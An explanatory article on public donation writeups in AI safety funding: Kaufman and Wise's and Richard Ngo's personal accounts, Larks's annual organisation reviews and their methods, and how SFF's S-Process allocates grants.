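# Public donation writeups in AI safety funding

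## What a donation writeup is, and how donors explain their own gifts

A donation writeup is a public text in which a person, under a real name or a pseudonym, explains where they give money or would give it, and why. The practice developed in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time help others most, and spread to people who fund AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Most writeups appear on personal blogs or on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Many come out in December, when American donors finalise their donations for the tax year. Some take a minute to read, while others, such as the annual comparisons of AI safety organisations that a pseudonymous writer called Larks posted up to 2021, take more than an hour.

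A donor who lists recipients and stops there has not written one. In *Where did you donate this year?* (2025), a thread on the EA Forum, one reader split a tenth of their income five ways, half of it to a fund for global catastrophic risks, and gave no reasons. (Another gave to a malaria charity because it had beaten an animal charity in a club vote, which is at least a reason.)

A fund's grant report gives reasons for its grants, but its writers owe an explanation to the people whose money they manage, while someone who gives away their own salary owes nobody an explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on its grants, fits neither case neatly because he writes as an individual about someone else's money.

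In a charity's appeal, the organization asking for money makes its own case, though appeals do borrow from writeups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety, raised $589,248 from 251 donors in its autumn 2016 fundraiser, $160,000 short of its target. On the fundraiser's page, MIRI (2016) referred readers to four people's evaluations of it as "external endorsements".

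Publicly explaining one's donations is only a weak norm. Some people do it and others thank them, but nobody has to. In *Staff Members' Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025), seventeen employees of the charity evaluator GiveWell volunteered to explain their gifts, as colleagues have done every year since 2013. Giving What We Can (2025), an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, also published gifts only from staff who wished to share them. Outside these circles, social pressure discourages people from announcing their gifts. Giving What We Can's *Should charity be anonymous?* observes that people who happily announce a new job online find it distasteful to announce a donation.

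### Who pays for AI safety, and what a small gift adds

Individuals who write up their own gifts give little compared with the largest funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public project proposals, shows Coefficient Giving as by far the largest. Coefficient, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave about $409 million in 2025 and plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million in 2025. SFF, which long distributed the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, organised about $35 million in funding that year and $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, joined as its second funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI. The 2026 expectations for all thirteen funders in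 Manifund's table add up to roughly $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives to another.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used to be an obvious place to give for small donors who did not want to choose projects themselves. It pooled donations and made mostly small grants, totalling about $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers stepped down in August 2026 and explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing it because donors had trusted them in particular with the money. Its successor, described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. A single well-off donor can give that much, so a personal gift can matter a lot to a new project even when it is a tiny share of the field's total funding.

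How much a donation matters depends on its marginal value, the good that the next dollar does rather than the average dollar. An organisation can have a strong record and no good use for another $10,000. A donation's effect also depends on fungibility, the degree to which one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient. If someone gives $1,000 and a large funder responds by cutting its own grant by $600, the recipient gains $400, and the other $600 in effect goes wherever the large funder sends it next.

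Open Philanthropy was unusually direct with small donors in December 2015, when Holden Karnofsky asked its staff for suggestions that individuals might consider. Each came with a line on why Open Philanthropy had not already filled the funding gap itself. Chloe Cockburn, who handled criminal justice, had recommended $1.75 million for a new group seeking more than $10 million. She wanted the group to have many donors, and guessed that a given sum would help it more if it came from an individual than from Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead admitted that nobody had investigated how his pick, a nuclear-policy fund, would use more money. None of the listed suggestions was for AI. Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who was among the staff making suggestions, gave their own money to GiveWell's top charities instead.

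The tradition continued ten years later in *Suggestions for Individual Donors* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), which named METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR takes no money from AI companies but competes with them for staff, so it needs funds for salaries. METR was not a Coefficient grantee, and the entry does not give the reason. That explanation was the most useful part of the 2015 format for anyone worried about fungibility. Coefficient's staff also publish their personal gifts, a custom they took from GiveWell. One of them, Norma Altshuler, says in Coefficient Giving (2025) that she does not give to the groups whose grants she handles at work.

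### The parts of a personal account, and the case for publishing one

A full account of a donor's own giving includes the amount or share of income given, the recipients, the reasons, the alternatives rejected, any ties to the recipients, and any changes of mind. Few donors include all of this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came close in late 2016 when he explained why he was giving to MIRI for the first time.

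Cotton-Barratt justified his donation to MIRI by its marginal value. He did not fully endorse MIRI's research, and his opinion of it had barely changed, but other groups were now building an academic field of AI safety. He thought those groups lacked people more than money, whereas MIRI had just missed its fundraising target, so extra money there would probably affect the next year's work. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because the money might do more at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, or MIRI might hire researchers who would otherwise do something better. He disclosed that he knew several of MIRI's staff but did not say how much he gave.

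Bensinger (2016) soon recommended the piece to potential donors in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* as an "outside perspective". Larks complained in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* that it contained little evaluation of the alternatives. The complaint is fair about depth, since Cotton-Barratt named other options but gave most of them a line or two. Larks was much harder on Open Philanthropy's report on MIRI, which disclosed, among other things, that some analysts and subjects shared a house.

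The oldest reason for publishing a donation is that giving spreads by example. *To Inspire People to Give, Be Public About Your Giving* (Wildeford, 2014) argued that most people don't think of giving away a large share of their salary until they see someone else do it. *Put Your Mouth Where Your Money Is* (Silver and Small, 2023), a field experiment on encouraging donors to talk about charity, starts from a similar premise. This is a reason for donors to publish the percentage they give, but it gives them little reason to publish their reasoning.

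A better reason for that comes from an argument Larks made in December 2023 about charities raising money from the public. An organisation deciding whether to run a fundraiser will normally estimate how much it could raise and how useful the money would be, then go ahead if that justifies the staff time. Larks thought this calculation left out benefits that fall mostly on other people. Somebody who reads the appeal and doesn't donate may still give to a different group, apply for a job in the field years later, or vote differently. A public appeal also draws criticism. Large funders are busy and may turn an applicant down without a long explanation, while strangers on a forum will explain their objections at length. Staff dislike this, so organisations invite less criticism than would be good for everyone else, who want money kept away from bad projects.

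Larks conceded that charities might drift toward whatever is easiest to raise money for. One commenter, who had spent summers knocking on doors for a health charity, added that members of the public hardly ever offer useful criticism. Another had found large donors more willing than small ones to work through a complicated case. These objections apply more to street fundraising than to posts on a forum full of specialists, but such posts are scarce. A commenter on *Appealing to the Public*, a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, said that most organisations they knew got nearly all their money from a handful of institutions. Kaufman wrote in the post that a group asking the community for funds should be ready to name milestones and measurable outcomes.

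Larks was writing about charities, but part of the argument also applies well to donors. A donor who publishes their reasons gives the recipient an assessment that its large funders may never have written down, and lets better-informed people correct that assessment. The argument about outreach applies less well, because most people who read a stranger's donation post on the EA Forum have already heard of AI safety.

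### Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise

Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, keep a public list of their gifts, starting with $168 to Save the Children in 2003. *Donations* lists their income, total giving and percentage given for each year, followed by every gift with its date. Kaufman writes there that they want to be open about their own giving because they urge others to give. They have pledged 30% of their income but aim for half, and they gave between 47% and 54% each year from 2014 to 2024. In 2021, when Kaufman worked at Google, half of their income was $400,000.

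The couple's choice of recipients has changed a lot. *More Than Most*, a profile published by Kaufman's old college, Swarthmore, shows them relying on GiveWell and caring mainly about diseases such as malaria. From 2017 to 2021 they gave about half of each year's money to funds for effective altruism projects. In 2022 they gave to a congressional candidate, their first since college, because of his work on pandemic preparedness. In 2024 four-fifths of an $80,000 gift went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

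Kaufman has explained his household's finances every two years since 2014. In the summer of 2022, he posted about leaving Google and about passing up pay. A reader commenting on *Limits of Giving* (2021) asked whether he would give away all of an unexpected $50 million, and he replied that if the sum were large enough, he would quit his job to work on distributing it.

In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (May 2026) announced that the couple had drawn on savings to give 81% of their 2025 income. He had two reasons for hurrying. First, people who have made money in the AI boom will probably give more soon, so donations now can build up the organisations that will have to spend that money. Second, he thinks very powerful AI is coming quickly, so now is when money can most affect how it goes.

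Events so far have supported the prediction about money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported in November that the seven founders of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had committed to give away shares worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also quoted Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, making a point close to Kaufman's about how hard it is to deploy that much money. Whether a dollar given in 2025 did more good than one given in 2027 still depends on who received it. The argument applies well to a young group that hires the person who will later run a much bigger budget, but less well to GiveWell's global health fund, which received about $10,500 of the 2025 money.

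Kaufman argues for spending savings because they would be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unneeded if it goes very well, since everyone would be rich. Savings would buy the couple a better life only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he considers increasingly unlikely.

Kaufman's argument about savings is weakest for the middle outcomes. In the same post, he gives about a 35% chance to a "weird" 2028, in which people are alive but things are not clearly good, and money might matter a lot in that case. He responds in a footnote that he has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much. His forecasts also leave about a 45% chance that the world will not have changed substantially by 2028. That is compatible with his argument because retirement is much further off than 2028, but anyone who expects slower progress will find the argument much weaker.

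He protects himself against being wrong with money many readers don't have. If the couple paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million, and tenants pay them $4,800 a month. In the post's monthly budget, they donated $11,900 and took $6,400 out of savings. Meanwhile, stock returns in their retirement accounts raised their net worth by 18% after inflation.

The comments are mostly admiring. One reader, with far smaller retirement savings, said the post made them slightly anxious and wondered whether to give less. Another proposed a bet on when transformative AI would arrive. Another comment politely asked where the money had gone, because Kaufman's post covered how much and when but named no recipients. He replied with links to a list of them and to separate posts on why the couple now favour political donations.

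A reader can reconstruct the 81% from the list. A payment of $42,172 on 25 December was split equally among GiveWell's fund, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Civic AI Security Program and the Alliance for Secure AI Action. The American Security Fund and the Secure AI Project each got $50,156 on 6 January, which Kaufman counts toward 2025 because transferring stock took time. These payments add up to $142,484, the year's official total, so the couple left out the $29,200 they gave to political candidates, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who were running for Congress. Counting that money would raise the share to 97%. They also left out $61,000 of salary that Kaufman declined from his employer, SecureBio.

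### Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, started with a list of recipients, which he drew up while considering whether to join a round in which holders of OpenAI shares could donate them. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025) records eight gifts worth about $460,000. Of this, $360,000 was his own money, more than ten times what he had given in any earlier year, because he had just sold OpenAI shares for the first time. The other $100,000 came from Manifund, which lets chosen individuals direct some of its money.

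He gave most recipients a line or so:

- **Lightcone, $100,000.** It runs LessWrong, and Ngo respects the judgment of its head, Oliver Habryka.
- **Sahil, $100,000.** Ngo admires this researcher's overall vision for AI but is unsure the current plans will achieve it.
- **Apart Research, $100,000 of Manifund's money.** It runs hackathons where newcomers try safety research.
- **The Alignment of Complex Systems group, $50,000.** Ngo respects the thinking of Jan Kulveit, one of its researchers.
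- **Janus, $50,000.** Ngo calls this pseudonymous experimenter on language models the Jane Goodall of AI.
- **Inference Magazine, about $25,000.** The money paid for a public debate in London on whether AI progress could suddenly accelerate.
- **Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, $20,000.** It supported conferences on the theory of agents.
- **Palladium, $15,000.** Ngo likes this magazine's thinking on politics and noted its tight budget.

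He began by giving "on behalf of the AI safety community", asking what the field as a whole ought to fund. Through spending the money, he came to think this was the wrong question for him. He controls such a tiny fraction of the field's money that his share hardly alters the overall balance, and he has spent years developing views that few others hold. If those views are right, they can lead him to projects that other donors will miss, where his money can do an unusual amount of good. By this standard, he would have given Apart perhaps half as much and the debate nothing. The gifts to Sahil, Janus and Kulveit's group clearly meet it, because he has his most productive research conversations with them.

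A reader asked what had turned Ngo against public outreach. Ngo answered that he used to attribute other people's great successes to luck, but now believes that a few people are much better than the rest, so he no longer wants to recruit widely and hope for the best. The reader then asked whether this meant giving up on outreach or aiming it higher, for instance at very competitive fellowships.

Ngo's argument is strongest as a case for division of labour. Coefficient has dozens of people working on AI grants and does not need Ngo to duplicate their work, whereas he has spent hours talking with Sahil. But the method can only find people the donor already talks to, and outsiders can't easily tell good research taste from a liking for one's friends. The closer the spending is to the donor's own work, the harder it is to judge. Ngo decided that his best next bet was to hire research assistants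 for himself, and he put the word "donation" in quotation marks when he said this would take most of next year's budget.

He also advised people against donating unless they have a few million dollars, because he wants influential people to make decisions without feeling poor. One commenter objected that this rules out nearly everyone in rich countries, and that many people without millions feel secure enough to give. The advice also seems to conflict with his hope that others will fund Sahil, Janus and Kulveit's group.

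### What a reader can check

| | Kaufman and Wise | Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 81%, with the income | No figure |
| Timing | Date of every gift | Rough order |
| Reasons for each recipient | Few, mostly in other posts | A line for most |
| Alternatives turned down | Almost none | Public outreach, most AI governance work |
| Ties | Declined salary at Kaufman's employer | Research conversations with several recipients |
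| Changes of mind | Predictions from 2024, graded | One gift he would cut, one he would drop |

Kaufman's account is easier to audit. The arithmetic is correct, the exclusions are visible, and outsiders can confirm his sizeable gifts to congressional candidates because American law makes them public. Readers can also compare his 2024 predictions with what happened. But the account gives them almost no information for judging whether the Secure AI Project was a better choice than some other policy group.

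Ngo says more about why he gave, but readers can't test most of his reasons. His respect for Habryka, for example, is useful to someone who has followed Ngo's work and found his judgment good, but close to useless to anyone else. Coefficient's staff give much the same warning about their own short suggestions. The easiest of Ngo's gifts to verify is the one he made through Manifund with someone else's money, because Manifund publishes its grants.

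Ties also change after publication. By November 2026 Ngo was on Manifund's list of evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka had announced that July. People who read the 2025 post now should know about this tie, though it is not improper and he could not have disclosed it then. Neither donor compared the chosen groups with the ones that got nothing, which takes far more reading than most people will do for their own gifts.

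## How to compare organisations from published work

Larks did that reading every year from 2016 to 2021. He started because he could find assessments of single organisations but no comparison between them. He was a professional investor, and he likened the job to a securities analyst's, collecting and comparing publicly available facts to see who turns money into useful research most efficiently. The first review came out in December 2016, though its title says "2017". The last is now five years old, too old to base a donation on, but an outsider could still copy most of the method to compare organisations today.

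### From papers to a verdict

Larks began with the year's papers, counting from December to November because he published in December. Most had authors at several institutions, so he had to decide which organisations to credit. In 2016 he gave most of the credit to the first author's employer. If an author belonged to both a university and a safety organisation, he credited the safety organisation. He gave MIRI only partial credit for an impressive paper about AI systems that reason about each other, because the lead author had been at the Australian National University.

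Judging a paper's worth was harder, because nobody can measure how much a theorem reduces the risk from AI in the way GiveWell can estimate the cost of saving a life. Larks asked how much the paper added to what people knew, and whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. In 2016 he was more confident that the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would turn out useful, but he thought nobody else would do MIRI's very abstract mathematics if MIRI stopped. Cost didn't decide between them either, since MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million.

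Cost mattered more in Larks's assessment of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that writes about AI and other dangers. GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, while MIRI spent $1.9 million, and Larks found GCRI's figure shockingly low for the amount of research it produced.

A donor needs to know the marginal value of extra money, but dividing output by budget gives only an average. Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate the marginal value by concentrating on papers by MIRI's recent hires, since extra donations would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this could mislead. For example, an organisation's five researchers might write ten papers a year. If it hires two more who write four, but the original five drop to eight, the new hires look productive even though total output has risen by only two papers. Larks was right that a donor has to consider the total,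 but his figures covered a single year, so they could not show how the total would change with more money.

Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, partly to keep the organisations accountable. He also worried that donors who look for brilliant people over-fund their own friends and people who talk well. This objection applies less to Larks's own donations than to Ngo's, but Ngo can fund people who have not published anything yet.

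Before publishing, Larks sent organisations the sections about them. By 2021 he was sending drafts to representatives of at least 22. FHI asked him to leave it out of the 2017 comparison and he agreed, although he said it would otherwise have been a strong candidate for donations. In 2021 he also asked each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded, and the LTFF was the clear favourite. Some respondents may have hoped for LTFF grants themselves, but Larks thought most were honest, and organisations know things about each other that outsiders don't.

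His disclosures were unusually useful at first. In 2017 he listed a past fellowship at MIRI, a job application to FHI and friendships at every organisation he compared except GCRI, so he suggested that readers worried about bias give GCRI extra weight. In 2019 he declined to evaluate SFF and Open Philanthropy because he had conflicts of interest with both. By 2021 he had many conflicts, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all individually, so he told readers to assume that he might have one with any organisation in the review. That was honest, but readers could not tell which of his judgements to discount more than others.

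Larks's last step was to print his verdict in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "LTFF" becomes "YGSS". He wanted readers to decide for themselves before they saw where he was giving. This was a good idea for people who had read the review, but it was easy to get around. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, explained how to find and decode the conclusion. For readers who didn't want to do that, it linked directly to the donation page of Larks's top choice, although Larks had named four recipients that year without ranking them.

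### How long the money would last

Larks used runway as a rough measure of urgency. From 2019 he calculated it like this:

**Runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's budget**

In 2021, 80,000 Hours had about $6.6 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $3.6 million the next year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a runway of about 1.8 years. AI Safety Support, which coached people starting out in the field, had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so its runway was about 0.7 years. On these numbers, AI Safety Support needed money sooner.

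Runway estimates depend heavily on an organisation's spending plans. AI Safety Support spent only $170,000 in 2021 and was proposing to increase that almost fourfold. At its old rate of spending, its $440,000 would have lasted 2.6 years. For 80,000 Hours, using past rather than planned spending makes less difference, lengthening the runway from 1.8 years to 2.2. A short runway can mean that a group is about to run out of money or that it has ambitious plans, and donors should ask which before treating it as an emergency.

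In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves were plenty, and later he allowed about 18 months. He argued that a charity holding more is keeping money that could be doing good now, and has less need to convince donors that it is worth funding. He acknowledged that charities want reserves because closing and restarting is expensive. But he did not choose where to give based on runway. In 2019 he donated to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley with 2.2 years of runway, but not to MIRI, which had 1.4 years.

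### Where Larks gave

The table shows the gifts Larks announced in his six verdicts, decoded from the cipher. He did not say how much he gave. Among the recipients, AI Impacts studied questions such as when advanced AI might arrive, Ought worked on using machine learning to help people reason, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave practical support to university research groups.

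| Year | Recipients | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, leaning towards MIRI; less to GCRI | MIRI's work was harder to replace, FHI's likelier to be useful |
| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; much less to AI Impacts | GCRI produced a lot on a tiny budget |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI; plans to reward individual researchers for finished work | MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results |
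| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the LTFF | Few other ways to fund technical work; the LTFF could reach small projects |
| 2020 | CHAI and the LTFF; probably BERI | CHAI could make better use of extra money than other strong technical groups |
| 2021 | The LTFF | It supported individual researchers; BERI would probably have come second |

The biggest change came in 2018, after MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Larks, who had given to MIRI for years, saw the case for this, because some safety research might help people build dangerous systems. But donors would see the same empty list of publications if the research had failed, or if a clever team was fooling itself. Funding anyone who promises that their secret work is important invites charlatans, while refusing pressures honest researchers to publish things they shouldn't. Larks suggested that large donors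 could inspect the secret work and vouch for it, but he saw no sign that this was happening, so he stopped giving to MIRI.

Larks was probably right not to fund MIRI's undisclosed research in 2018. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had been most excited about and said it was considering a change of strategy. But Larks could not have known this in 2018, and a rule of funding only visible work would also have turned down a brilliant secret project.

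Several of the recipients have since closed or changed a great deal. FHI shut in April 2024 after years of trouble with its university. Ought turned its main project into a company, Elicit, in 2023. The LTFF, Larks's only choice in 2021, is closing. Since 2024, MIRI has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the race to superintelligence.

### What counting papers misses

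A new organisation has no papers to count. Larks accepted this, and thought that people who know the founders should fund the first few years and strangers like him should donate once there is a record, much as venture capital gives way to the stock market. For example, when CHAI launched in August 2016 with more than $5 million, Larks wished it luck but waited to donate. Two years later it had published plenty of research, which impressed him, and he gave. This approach depends on somebody else funding the early years, and a small group without rich backers might not last long enough for Larks to review it.

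The preference for papers also affected older organisations. When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to posts on its own research forum. Larks decided to wait until somebody wrote them up as papers, because outsiders could hardly judge them as they stood. He admitted that leaving the posts out made 2017 look like a bad year, whereas MIRI might be speeding up if he counted them. AI Impacts had a similar problem in 2020 because it published much of its work on web pages that it kept updating. A commenter from the group pointed to its annual summary as a fuller record than the list in the review.

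Work that produces no text fared worse in these comparisons. Larks thought the Future of Life Institute had helped make AI risk respectable among researchers, but he could not tell how much credit it deserved. In 2016 he wrote that he did not know how to evaluate three groups that trained people, gave career advice or raised money, and that he would rather say nothing than do it badly. Saying nothing is better than inventing a score, but a reader who skims the rankings could easily mistake it for a low opinion.

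Larks also made at least one unfair comparison. In 2016, and again in 2017, he criticised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) for publishing no research over several years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run the centre from its early days, replied in the comments that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015. Before that, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the only employee, working part-time on raising money and planning the research. CSER had therefore been doing research for only about a year when Larks first criticised it, which is little time to get papers through peer review.

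Larks sent CSER a draft in both 2016 and 2017. The centre was too busy with its annual conference to read the 2016 draft, and in 2017 the claim was published anyway. Anyone copying the method should ask each organisation when its first researcher started, which is quicker than inviting comments on a whole draft.

### Flint on growth

Alex Flint, who had helped review the drafts in 2016 and 2017, made a deeper criticism in *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He disagreed with Larks's theory of how the field would succeed. But he admired the review and largely shared its low opinion of most published writing on strategy and policy. He told a commenter that good strategy research is important but extremely hard to do.

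In the theory Larks called the research flywheel, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts new people. Solving some of these problems brings the field prestige and attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. Flint thought this was completely wrong. He argued that, by default, adding researchers makes it harder for anyone to do deep work, because most people can't ignore the mess around them. He compared this to a company that hires too fast or a program with too much code, which becomes harder to improve. He wanted the field to aim for depth and accept growth as an unfortunate side effect.

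A commenter named Linda doubted that a research field is much like a company. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, so more bad papers would not bother him. She put more of the blame on the pressure to publish constantly. Flint narrowed his claim in reply. He was glad to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, but objected to drawing people in with prestige and other incentives.

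The narrower claim is more convincing but harder to use. Flint based it on his experience of companies and software, and gave no example of a research field that growth had ruined. He also admitted that he had no quick way of telling which papers were deep, and that judging this was extremely difficult even for research several years old. Larks's method doesn't solve this problem. If the best paper of 2018 only becomes obvious in 2028, a reviewer writing in December 2018 will often reward the wrong organisation, however carefully they read.

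### Whether advocacy helps

Larks's low opinion of public campaigning affected his rankings more than his judgement of any paper. He believed governments make technical policy by consulting experts, so no useful AI law would pass until leading researchers agreed on the need for one. He thought campaigning too early would make those researchers feel attacked. They might then treat safety as a nuisance to get around, and AI could end up as polarised as climate change. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation", and repeated this in every review.

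A commenter on the first review wrote that Larks's caution made sense if the field was already close to a winning path. The commenter was more pessimistic, so they preferred a riskier strategy in which much of the public came to understand the danger.

Michael Dickens, who publishes long accounts of where he donates and why, ranked policy advocacy first in his posts for 2024 and 2025. He thought there was a disturbingly high chance that somebody would build superintelligent AI before researchers worked out how to make it safe. If so, another good paper may come too late, and the best use of money is to persuade governments to slow AI development.

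Larks and Dickens could reach opposite verdicts on a hypothetical group that spends $500,000 a year campaigning for AI regulation and publishes no research. Larks would have no papers to credit to it and would suspect that its campaign did harm, so he would not treat a short runway as a reason to give. Dickens could put it near the top of his list. They could agree on every fact about its staff, budget and competence and still disagree, and reading more papers would not narrow the disagreement.

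Events since 2021 partly support each of them. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the expert support that Larks wanted to wait for had partly arrived. But a year later leading researchers disagreed over SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Some of the hostility that Larks predicted appeared, though there were eminent scientists on both sides. On balance, his argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2016. That doesn't show that any particular campaign is worth funding, and advocacy groups are at least as hard to evaluate from outside as when Larks gave up trying.

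### The shallow reviews

Nobody has continued Larks's annual comparison in the same form. The closest equivalent is a series of "shallow reviews" that Gavin Leech and several colleagues began in November 2023, with new editions in December 2024 and December 2025. The reviews sort technical safety research by agenda, meaning a line of work with a common aim, whereas Larks sorted it by organisation. A typical entry summarises the idea and how it is supposed to help, then lists some of the people working on it, recent papers and published criticism. In the 2024 edition, the writers warned that they were not specialists in most of these areas and had spent only about an hour on each entry.

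Leech and his colleagues wrote their reviews mainly to help new researchers find their way around and to let anyone look up what was going on, rather than to direct donations. They also hoped to show funders what already had money, but found this difficult to establish. The reviews sort work by agenda, which avoids some of Larks's trouble over which organisation deserves credit for a paper, and they include work inside AI companies that donors cannot fund. A donor who finds a promising agenda in the reviews still has to find out which groups working on it accept donations, how much money they have, and what they would do with more.

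## How to report from inside a grant round

Applicants to a grant round have to answer those questions in writing, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects every application to have its own team, budget and plan. The people who read the applications learn things that an outsider like Larks had to piece together, but most of them never publish any of it. Mowshowitz has published a lot about the three rounds, in 2021, 2024 and 2025, in which he was a recommender, one of the people SFF asks to evaluate applicants.

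### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) turns its recommenders' opinions into grants with a procedure called the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation" because the software simulates many ways of delegating the funder's decisions (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The steps below combine the announcement's description with Mowshowitz's accounts.

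1. Organisations apply. Since 2024, most have first needed a "speculation grant" from one of several trusted people who can send money quickly. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, received $200,000 from Tallinn to give away and used his blog to invite applications.
2. Tallinn chooses the recommenders, in 2021 partly at random. They declare conflicts of interest, and nobody can fund an applicant with whom they have one.
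3. Each recommender estimates how valuable successive dollars would be to each applicant. The first dollars usually matter most.
4. The recommenders meet three or four times, for about three hours each, and revise their numbers as they argue.
5. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will direct.
6. The software gives each recommender a turn to allocate $1,000 to whichever applicant they now value most, taking account of what everyone has already given. It repeats this until the money runs out.
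7. Tallinn can adjust the results. He also remains free to fund groups that the process passed over.

In this example with invented numbers, two recommenders, Ana and Raj, each have $30,000 to divide between a research lab and a policy group. To keep the example short, they allocate $10,000 per turn instead of $1,000. The table shows how much each of them values each successive $10,000.

| | Ana: lab | Ana: policy group | Raj: lab | Raj: policy group |
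|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Second $10,000 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third $10,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth $10,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Ana goes first and gives the lab $10,000. Raj would have done the same, but he values a second $10,000 for the lab at only 5, so he gives $10,000 to the policy group, which he values at 6. On their next turns, Ana gives the lab another $10,000 and Raj gives the policy group another $10,000. Ana values a third $10,000 for the lab at 1 and a third for the policy group at 3, so she gives her last $10,000 to the policy group. Raj gives his last $10,000 there too. The lab ends up with $20,000 and the policy group with $40,000.

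If the lab had persuaded Ana that it could make good use of more money, and she had raised her third number for it from 1 to 5, she would have given it her last $10,000. The two charities would then have received $30,000 each, without any change in Raj's opinions.

The software never compares Ana's 10 with Raj's 9, because they may not mean the same thing by a point. An applicant therefore does better with one enthusiastic supporter than with several mild ones. In 2025, the three members of the Freedom Track, who were supposed to give extra weight to liberty, accounted for nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI. Mowshowitz was one of them. SFF also runs a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's valuations, and it allocated nothing to MIRI.

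The 2021 version also treated a recommender who thought a project was useless the same as one who thought it was dangerous. Any recommender could keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, though the applicant would still get the money. Mowshowitz and his colleagues realised that not objecting would then look like an endorsement, and they voted unanimously to give up this power. By 2025, recommenders could publicly disendorse a grant instead. Only two grants on that year's list carry the asterisk that marks a disendorsement, and the larger is $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio.

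### What Mowshowitz told applicants in 2021

The 2021 round distributed $9.6 million through six recommenders. In December, Mowshowitz published a very long account of it, including ten things that would help an organisation get money. He made clear that he did not want organisations to do these things, but insiders already knew how the process worked, and he thought secrecy would only add to their advantage.

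His advice to ask for a lot of money was based on how recommenders calculated the value of a grant. At the time, they described each applicant with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how sharply the line between them curved. By default the line was straight, so if a charity convinced a recommender that it could use $1 million, the dollar after its first $500,000 would still be worth half as much as the first. If a charity could use only $100,000, the value of each extra dollar would fall towards zero as its funding approached that sum, so it would struggle to get even the modest amount it needed.

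Applicants also did better if their work was "legible", meaning that a stranger could easily see what it was supposed to achieve. Mowshowitz's example was a group promising AI policy papers about how unsafe actions are cheaper than safe ones. Knowing insiders helped as well, since the recommenders had little time and relied on people they trusted. But knowing a recommender too well could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone and thought this cost it a decent amount of money. An obvious risk of harm put recommenders off, especially when the likely benefit was small, while a harmless project with modest benefits could get through if it was cheap.

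These incentives mattered less to the strongest applicants, because SFF had more money than good places to put it. Mowshowitz believed that any recommender with sole control of the budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly had to convince one person that funding its project was better than doing nothing. A grant from that round is therefore very weak evidence for a small donor who wants the single best place for $1,000.

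Some commenters objected to Mowshowitz's tone. He had written that things in effective altruism were "deeply, deeply wrong", and one reader found that such language made his praise easy to miss. He replied that a person can think the NFL is great and still think it handles concussions terribly. A student who ran a college group asked what exactly was wrong. Mowshowitz said he had left out the details on purpose, so that readers would reason from the information themselves. The student answered that people outside the main organisations didn't have enough information to do that, which seems right. An insider's account is most useful to outsiders when it includes what they can't work out.

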